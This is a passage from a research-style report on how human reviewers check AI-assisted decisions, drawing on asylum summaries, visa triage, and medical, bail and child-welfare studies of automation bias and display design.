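Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before decision-makers used it and removed nearly one in ten because of faults. The Home Office counted missing references to the interview transcript among these faults. These references largely determine whether anyone can check the summary. If a summary states that the claimant "left home in March" and cites question 47, the decision-maker can verify this in a few seconds. Without the reference, they have to search the transcript or take the statement on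 trust.

The 23 minutes that decision-makers saved in the pilot do not account for the time specialists spent checking summaries, or for any time lost to faulty ones, because decision-makers received only summaries that had passed the check. If the Home Office used the tool without the specialists and the fault rate stayed at around 9 per cent, about 90 in every 1,000 claimants would have a faulty summary in their case packet. If it kept the specialists, it would have to pay for their time, and a thorough accuracy check means going through the transcript, which is the task the summary is supposed to shorten.

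The Home Office responds that decision-makers must already read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Having a summary beside the evidence may make reading it faster, but a time saving of a third would also be expected if some people had started to skim. To tell which it was, the evaluators would have needed to know which pages the decision-makers opened and for how long.

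*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English brings additional risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. In an invented example, a claimant says through an interpreter that "uncles" came to the house. If the word meant older men from the neighbourhood, as it might in some languages, a summary that mentioned "family members" would turn a threat from strangers into a domestic dispute. A decision-maker would have little reason to suspect the mistake.

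According to a legal opinion reported in 2026 by EIN, an immigration law information service, both asylum tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", when they could simply have indexed or organised the existing material. Chinook may keep a study plan out of view, but it mostly rearranges what is already in the database, whereas a generated summary can contain statements that are nowhere in the original.

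In the spring of 2026 the government still described the summaries as an aid that could not decide a claim. When a member of parliament asked in April how the Home Office was monitoring early use of the tools, the minister relied on this principle of keeping a "human in the loop" (Parallel Parliament). SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event notice from the London university, states that applicants are not told when decision-makers use the tools in their cases. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for findings to be published and independently reviewed, and for any future version to come with comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

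### How a packet distorts a case

The simplest distortion is omission, where the reviewer isn't shown something relevant. In Chinook, the study plan is missing from the row but available in the file, so an officer who suspects something is missing can look for it there. If the deployer has left a document out of the packet altogether, the reviewer would at least know what to ask for with a list of everything in the full file that marks the missing items.

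Compression replaces a long document with a short summary or a single number, which can omit crucial information even if nothing in it is false. Suppose two people each get a risk score of 70 out of 100. One missed two appointments because she was in hospital, and the other gave a false address. A reviewer who sees only the scores will treat them alike. Showing the parts of each score would help somewhat, but "missed appointments: 2" still leaves out the hospital stay. With a summary, the reviewer's best protection is a working reference from each statement to its source.

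A packet can also be out of date. When a tool copies information from one system into another, the copy may fall behind the original. If a spreadsheet takes its data on Monday and the applicant uploads a new bank statement on Tuesday, an officer who works from the spreadsheet on Wednesday could refuse her for lacking funds she has already shown she has. When IPIC caseworkers accept a recommendation, they confirm that they have updated other Home Office systems, which suggests that not all of those systems update automatically. Reviewers can't easily tell old data from current data without a date, but this is among the easier distortions to fix, since a screen can show the date of each item and warn the reviewer when the source has changed.

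Colour, rank and position can change how a reviewer reads evidence, even when the evidence is complete and accurate. Until August 2020 the Home Office used an algorithm to grade visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the system when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court. The campaigners argued that officers were more sceptical of red applications. If so, an officer might read an unexplained bank deposit as a gift in a green file but as fraud in a red one. The resulting refusals would then seem to confirm that the red grades were correct.

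One remedy would be to use the flag to route a case and then hide it from the reviewer, who would have to form a view from the evidence. The deployer would also learn more about the flag, since a reviewer who couldn't see it would have no reason to confirm it. But some flags contain facts the reviewer needs. An officer should know if the bank named in an application has reported forged statements, even if knowing this makes the review less independent. It would probably make sense to give the reviewer the fact about the bank and withhold the flag's colour.

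Unequal effort differs from the other distortions because it can push reviewers towards another decision even when they have all the right information and have drawn the right conclusion from it. IPIC makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Chinook gives no recommendation, but it makes a standard refusal easier to write than an individual one. To find this distortion, someone has to count the clicks, boxes and seconds that each possible decision requires, including the decision to ask for more information, which is easy to forget. Few officers will ask many questions if the screen offers "approve" and "refuse" but asking a question means sending an email and keeping the case open for a week.

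Omissions from a summary and the extra work of disagreeing with a recommendation can reinforce each other. If a summary leaves out the claimant's explanation, a reviewer who doubts the recommendation has to search the transcript for something to write in the explanation box.

### The case for selection

Reviewers should not simply get everything, because they may not read it all. Before Chinook, officers had access to the whole file, but it was spread over several slow screens, and an officer may never read a document that takes a minute to load. In *Ocran*, the Federal Court quoted an earlier judgment on the enormous pressure on visa officers to produce a large volume of decisions every day. A good one-page view could help an officer under that pressure read more of the relevant evidence.

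In the *Mehrara* litigation, the applicants filed an affidavit from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation in government, to explain Chinook to the court. It was 1,105 pages long, including 1,046 pages of exhibits. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, it would take nearly 31 hours to read. IRCC asked the court to strike out the whole affidavit. The judge admitted it but gave no weight to the many portions that contained argument or legal opinion.

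The judge also relied on a selection, which was reasonable, but he had the entire affidavit, chose for himself what to disregard, and explained his choice in a public judgment after both sides had argued about it. A visa officer or asylum decision-maker usually receives a selection made by someone else or by software, perhaps without any knowledge of which detail would decide the case. The officer can still make good use of it if it is clear what has been left out and the original is a click away. But with 43 seconds per case, as calculated earlier, even a perfect link to a transcript is of little use.

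## How does seeing the AI's answer change a reviewer's judgement?

Even a reviewer with a complete case packet and time to read it usually sees the AI's answer along with the evidence. A right answer may correct the reviewer's mistake, but a wrong one may lead the reviewer to abandon a correct view. Researchers can measure both effects by giving people the same evidence with and without an AI output, or with right and wrong outputs. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers can usually check answers against a reference diagnosis.

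### A failing AI and 48 physicians

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The students made up 37.5 per cent of the group. Each participant worked through four blocks of ten recordings, half of them abnormal, and could replay a recording as often as they liked. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96 per cent.

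The researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand so that they got worse with each block, until every answer in the last block was wrong. The picture of the sound wave in that block also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another clue that something had broken.

Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers show how well physicians did unaided.

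| Block | AI answers that were right | Physicians' accuracy after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

By the end, the physicians were doing only slightly better than the 50 per cent that random guessing would have scored on average. The recordings had not become harder, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because unaided accuracy did not change significantly from block to block. Physicians who had already classified a recording correctly were switching to the AI's wrong answer.

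They also made the opposite mistake. In the first block, they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every AI suggestion, but they overrode enough correct ones to score only 81 per cent.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed a decline. The other 30 did not report one, although the AI had just been wrong on ten recordings in a row.

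### Why judging first did not help

Making people commit to a view before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means using techniques that make a person think a case through. The rationale is that seeing an answer early anchors people, who then tend to look for evidence that fits it. Someone who has already examined the evidence should be able to treat the AI's answer as one more piece of information.

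Schlicker and colleagues expected the physicians who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors, but overall they did no better. In the last block they did worse, averaging 52 per cent against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap was little more than one recording in ten, and scores varied widely within both groups, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The physicians who judged first were also no better at noticing the decline. Eight of the 24 reported it when asked, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first.

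One possible reason is that the physicians doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell as the experiment went on, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI fell more slowly. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to question their own judgement.

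A rough calculation shows that this was not foolish. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, the physician would expect about 19 in which only the AI is right and about three in which only the physician is right, so the AI should be right in about six out of seven disagreements. But if the AI's true accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent, the physician is right in four out of five disagreements.

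So an independent view helps only if the reviewer also has some idea of how reliable the AI is now. The published procedure includes no step for telling participants the correct answers. Their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI, which on the same assumptions would have risen from about one recording in four in the first block to eight in ten in the last. A physician who still believed the 96 per cent figure would probably have attributed the increase to a run of their own mistakes.

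A trial with a language model also found no overall advantage in judging first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 American physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who wrote down their own answers first scored 75 per cent before seeing the model's answers and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the model's answers first scored 85 per cent. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of much less than ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's answers first scored a significant 8.9 points higher.

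Part of the explanation may be that judging first also changed the model's answers. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to disregard them, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. Its second opinion was therefore not fully independent of the physician's. A deployer that wants reviewers to judge first should keep their answers away from the system until it has produced its own.

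*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other in sequence. A sequential hand-off is not quite the same as judging first, but the result doesn't support the idea that separating the two judgements is generally better. Schlicker and colleagues note that making clinicians judge first may also preserve their skills, though diagnosis would take longer.

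### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

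| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much worse a radiologist does with a wrong suggestion than alone. But very experienced radiologists would presumably not get more than half of their mammograms wrong without a misleading suggestion.

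Since then, researchers have found similar effects when the AI overlooks something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. These misses are omission errors, as described earlier. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases in which the AI was often wrong.

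Physicians trained in AI literacy can still be misled by an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial first released in 2025, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned significantly less accurately than those who received error-free suggestions. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,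 adding accuracy ratings to the suggestions raised scores by 7.6 points.

Advice from a human can have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A deployer who adds a second human reviewer should therefore expect that person to defer somewhat to the first reviewer's decision if they see it.

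Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, in which the AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they discounted it too heavily. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians who saw a model's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 per cent of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for those who did not. The model alone did so in 77.1 per cent. The suggestions rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, so most of the gap between the assisted clinicians and the model came from clinicians not following good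 advice.

AI assistance can also help in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and the image-reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Radiologists who would follow an error planted in the AI's answer may still find more cancers over a year with the AI than without it.

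### Bail decisions in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how an algorithm's advice affected real court decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

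*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial, which the researchers ran themselves. They calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
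| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. Some decisions moved towards cash bail and others towards a signature bond, so the total use of cash bail hardly changed. Judges still rejected almost half (162 of 335) of the cash bail recommendations they saw.

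It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But since cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges who see the recommendation give signature bonds to two more of these people in every hundred cases, they must be demanding needless cash bail from two fewer. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

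They found no significant difference in accuracy. They also estimated that always following the algorithm would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. So the judges' resistance to its harsher recommendations seems mostly sensible.

This is in line with other research on courts. In their review, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that algorithmic advice has changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all, but they also found large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to such advice.

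### Why the judges moved so little

The contrast with the medical experiments comes partly from what the researchers measured. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy separately for suggestions they had deliberately made wrong. The Dane County figures average over all cases, including those where the judge and the algorithm would have agreed anyway. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in about 30 per cent of cases, and agreement could rise only in those. The rise of 5.6 points is modest but not negligible, since it means that the recommendation removed, on balance, nearly one in five of those disagreements.

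The judge's task also differed from the radiologist's. A radiologist who departs from a mammogram's reference rating has made a mistake. A bail recommendation, however, combines a forecast with a view about how much risk is tolerable, so a judge can accept the forecast completely and still think that a one-in-four chance of a new offence does not justify demanding money the person may not have.

The judges may have learned little from the algorithm, because age and criminal record are obvious things to consider at a bail hearing. A physician who is unsure about a faint murmur has more reason to rely on a second opinion. The laboratory researchers had also deliberately made their systems credible, by starting one experiment with ten correct suggestions and giving an accuracy figure of 96 per cent in the other.

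The effect may have been larger than the trial measured. The same judge handled cases with and without the algorithm's recommendation, and could have learned from the cases with it what the algorithm would probably recommend in the others. If so, the comparison would miss some of the algorithm's influence.

Judges are used to making their own decisions and have the authority to do so. The Polish employment advisors described earlier had heavy workloads, and some had managers who prohibited overrides, conditions that neither a bail hearing nor a laboratory reproduces. These findings therefore don't show that people resist algorithms in real work and follow them only in laboratories.

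### Differences between reviewers

People varied widely around these averages. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If they had all been equally likely to get each recording right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 16 points over ten recordings. Some physicians were evidently much better than others at resisting the wrong answers.

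Experience accounts for some of this, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63 per cent of readings either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Experience reduced the effect in the mammogram experiment but did not remove it, and it made no difference in the heart-sound experiment.

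Ability can also vary among people who do the same job. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, studied this in face recognition, where software often proposes a match and a person then checks it. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), they gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face-recognition ability and compared people's judgements of how similar faces look with the results from six commercial and open-source systems. People who scored higher on the test were much more likely to agree with the algorithms. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

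Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better at the task than a given model, and that organisations need "a measure of how good a person is". A reviewer who is poor at telling faces apart may approve a false match even after a long, careful look.

But the study compared people with algorithms and did not ask people to check an algorithm's proposed matches, so it doesn't show how many false matches a good or bad reviewer would catch. The best recognisers may not always be the best reviewers. If they compare faces much as the algorithm does, they might mistake the same lookalikes for one person. To choose reviewers, a deployer would have to test them on the system's actual mistakes, using pairs of faces for which the right answer is known.

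### From the laboratory to daily casework

The experiments show that competent people sometimes give up a correct judgement when an AI contradicts it, even after seeing all the evidence and forming their own view. They cannot show how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers had the AI err far more often than a deployer would normally tolerate. The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases in the mammogram experiment and in half of the heart-sound recordings.

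Suppose instead that a system is wrong in five cases out of 100, and that reviewers working alone would decide 80 per cent of cases correctly, whether or not the system is right. With the system's help, they decide 90 per cent correctly where it is right but only 40 per cent where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 87.5 per cent, so the deployer can truthfully say that reviewers do better with AI. But the chance of a correct decision has halved for the people in the other five cases, who most needed a human check. This loss would not show up in an average like the one from Dane County, and researchers could not measure the overall gain from an experiment with planted errors.

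Reviewers in daily work could do better or worse than the physicians did. A caseworker may be able to settle a disagreement with the AI by phoning the claimant or asking a colleague, which the physicians could not do. Real consequences may also make people more careful. On the other hand, the physicians had no quota and could replay each recording as often as they wished. Errors that turn up once a week are also probably harder to spot than errors in every block.

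A single session also cannot show what months of working with AI do to a reviewer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study did not assign endoscopists or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. If the cause was a loss of skill, reviewers could become worse at forming an independent view the longer they work with a system.

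The experiments also leave out most of the problems that arise before a reviewer reaches a judgement. Every physician in the heart-sound study heard the full recording, so those who followed the AI could have used it to disagree. In the disability claim, a caseworker who sees only the AI's summary has no independent evidence to check a recommended refusal against. Even if the caseworker judged the claim before seeing the recommendation, that judgement would still rest on the AI's summary.

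## Which ways of presenting a case help reviewers find errors?

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a computer-generated risk score for each call. The county later discovered that a fault had made some scores wrong. The staff had still often made good decisions, unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, although both groups had good evidence available.

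### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A call worker decides whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county's tool uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be taken from home or reported again, and turns the highest estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If any child's score for being taken from home is 18 or higher, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without one.

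Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it could score a family with a long history of welfare cases as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the recalculated scores were the same as the displayed ones or close to them. When the two differed, the workers' decisions fitted the recalculated score better.

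This was clearest when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Their concern seems to have been justified, since after investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, but for only 15 per cent of the others in that band.

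Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They closed 43 per cent of the calls that the screen had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all calls marked that way. There was no clear sign that they discounted inflated scores below the top of the scale. This may be because a caller's alarming account contradicts a low score, while it is harder to point to anything that contradicts a high one.

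Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may have judged each call on its facts and given the score limited weight without noticing the fault. The screen didn't show the data behind the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing it would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

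The recalculated score is an imperfect benchmark because some records changed as cases developed. An investigation could add information that brought the recalculated score closer to the worker's decision. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault, but they could not rerun the same cases with a different screen. Controlled experiments can vary one part of a display at a time.

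### Explanations

The usual argument for showing reasons is that a reviewer can follow them and notice where one fails. If a caseworker sees "walks to the shop without difficulty" beside a recommended refusal, they have a specific claim to check, which they wouldn't have if they saw only "refuse".

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers prepared in advance. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

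| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high in all conditions because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. But adding an explanation increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. It also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Among those who received a wrong answer, 65 per cent said they would probably ask one when the answer had no explanation or links, compared with 28 per cent when it had an explanation.

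This may be because the researchers produced the explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asking it why that answer was correct. ChatGPT could write a fluent justification for either. An explanation written to justify an answer will seldom include the fact that would show the answer is wrong.

An explanation occasionally reveals that the answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. That is a real improvement, but most people still agreed despite the contradiction.

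In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people two competing answers, at least one of which had to be wrong, with an explanation for each. They used the questions an AI was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's preferred answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People therefore improved mostly by adopting good suggestions, with little evidence that they got better at catching bad ones.

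### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help reviewers see which recommendations to check most carefully. A reviewer who sees a recommendation with 60 per cent confidence should treat it as little more than a guess.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ten displays, including one with no AI help. Paid online workers judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The assistant judged about 60 per cent of these correctly, while people without help managed about 69 per cent.

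When the verdict on these sentences was wrong, people who saw it with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the drop was not statistically significant. The difference between these results may be partly luck, but showing the score did not prevent the drop, even though all the scores people saw for these sentences were low and the scores were fairly accurate on average.

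Such numbers can also help. In the follow-up trial with 72 physicians described earlier, accuracy ratings beside a language model's suggestions improved diagnostic reasoning. But a score is useful only to the extent that it reflects whether the AI is right, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Even a good confidence score may be more useful for choosing which cases to review than for showing to the reviewer. Jain and colleagues used the assistant's confidence to decide which sentences needed human judgement and accepted its verdict on the rest. Accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent, even though the people who judged the uncertain sentences had never seen the scores. A deployer could likewise use confidence scores to select cases for review without showing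 reviewers the scores, as suggested earlier for risk flags.

### Links and quotations

A link from a claim to its source lets the reviewer check that claim without searching the whole file. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only addition that made people both more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Links without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction.

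The benefit was limited because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Some participants also took the presence of links as a sign of quality. People who saw links were more confident in their final answers even when the AI had misled them, and a deployer should expect the same from reviewers who see references but don't open them.

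Reviewers don't have to click through to a source when the relevant passage is already on the screen. In the DeepMind experiment, showing a list of search results alone made no significant difference to accuracy. When the display also included short verbatim quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. In cases where the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. In cases where it was wrong, accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent unaided, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

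So even the best display in that experiment did not demonstrably help people on the cases the AI got wrong. It was better than the others because it helped people on the remaining cases without making them do worse on these. It also withheld the verdict, so people had to form their own view, as in the experiments where reviewers judged before seeing the AI's answer.

Quotations can also mislead, because someone has to select them. The disability claimant did say "I can walk to the shop", and a caseworker who followed the link to check would find those words in the transcript. The link needs to open the transcript at that place and show the surrounding sentences, so that the reviewer also sees that the claimant spends the rest of the day in bed.

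### Notices that something is missing

Links help reviewers check claims on the screen. An omitted fact has no link, so the reviewer has to think of it before looking for it. A notice such as "the transcript mentions exhaustion after walking; the summary does not" lets reviewers check the omission as they would check a claim on the screen.

Automatically alerting reviewers to omissions is difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes that differed by one planted error. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The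 more sensitive version of this method flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6 per cent of the complete ones.

Among notes from commercial products, the same version flagged 85 per cent of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44 per cent of those in which an earlier check had found no errors. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier check had missed, but a reviewer would still have to investigate all of them.

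Even experts disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately examined the ten most important omissions that a detection system proposed for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Of the 250 omissions, 56 per cent were considered meaningful by at least one clinician, but only 28 per cent by both. A reviewer who gets ten notices per case and finds four or five pointless may soon stop reading them.

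Some early evidence suggests that notices help the person who reads them. *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original documents and highlighted important sentences that the summary lacked. For a random selection of documents, they also saw the system's flags. All three highlighted more genuine omissions with the flags than without, and they took no longer per sentence. But all three co-authored the paper, and nobody scored the summaries they produced.

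A list of warnings can also narrow a reviewer's search. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people who build machine-learning models to look for unfair treatment in systems that rated employees. The participants examined statistics such as how often a model correctly recognised excellent work by Hispanic men. Software had flagged 12 of the statistics as suspicious. One version of the report highlighted these 12 among all the others, while the other listed only the 12, with the rest a click away. Each participant used both versions, with different data.

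| | Highlighted in the full report | Separate list |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged statistics chosen for investigation | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Unflagged statistics chosen for investigation | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Minutes spent | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Only the difference in unflagged statistics is significant. The researchers had told participants how to open the hidden statistics, and participants gave good reasons for choosing unflagged ones, such as the harm of wrongly rating someone a poor performer. The list narrowed what people investigated, but the study did not establish which choices were correct, so we can't tell whether they missed real bias. Some participants found the full report overwhelming. Highlighting seems the better choice for a few dozen items, but a reviewer with thousands of pages to check will need some kind of list.

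A list of the documents missing from a packet, as suggested earlier, needs no AI, but it won't reveal a missing sentence.

### AI summaries in place of documents

A summary saves reading time, which a reviewer could use for the difficult parts of the case. But if the summary replaces the documents, the reviewer can catch only errors that look implausible or conflict with something else they know.

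PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the closest experiment, in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Drafted replies differ from case summaries, but both give the reader finished prose that looks ready to use.

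It is unclear whether omissions are harder to spot than false statements. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in health care, concludes that they may be. But Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught about the same share of each, between a quarter and a third.

Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Clinicians who check notes of their own consultations can compare them with what they remember, but a benefits caseworker who reads a summary of someone else's interview cannot.

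A small piece of context can sometimes substitute for that memory. Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial note-taking products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A reader who sees "telephone" at the top of the note can tell at once that something is wrong, but without that word the examination looks routine. Details such as the date, the length of an interview and whether an interpreter took part take up almost no space, so it makes sense to keep them beside any summary.

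A summary is probably safest when reviewers use it as a guide to the documents, but some of the asylum summaries lacked the references this requires.

### Layout and the reviewer's idea of the job

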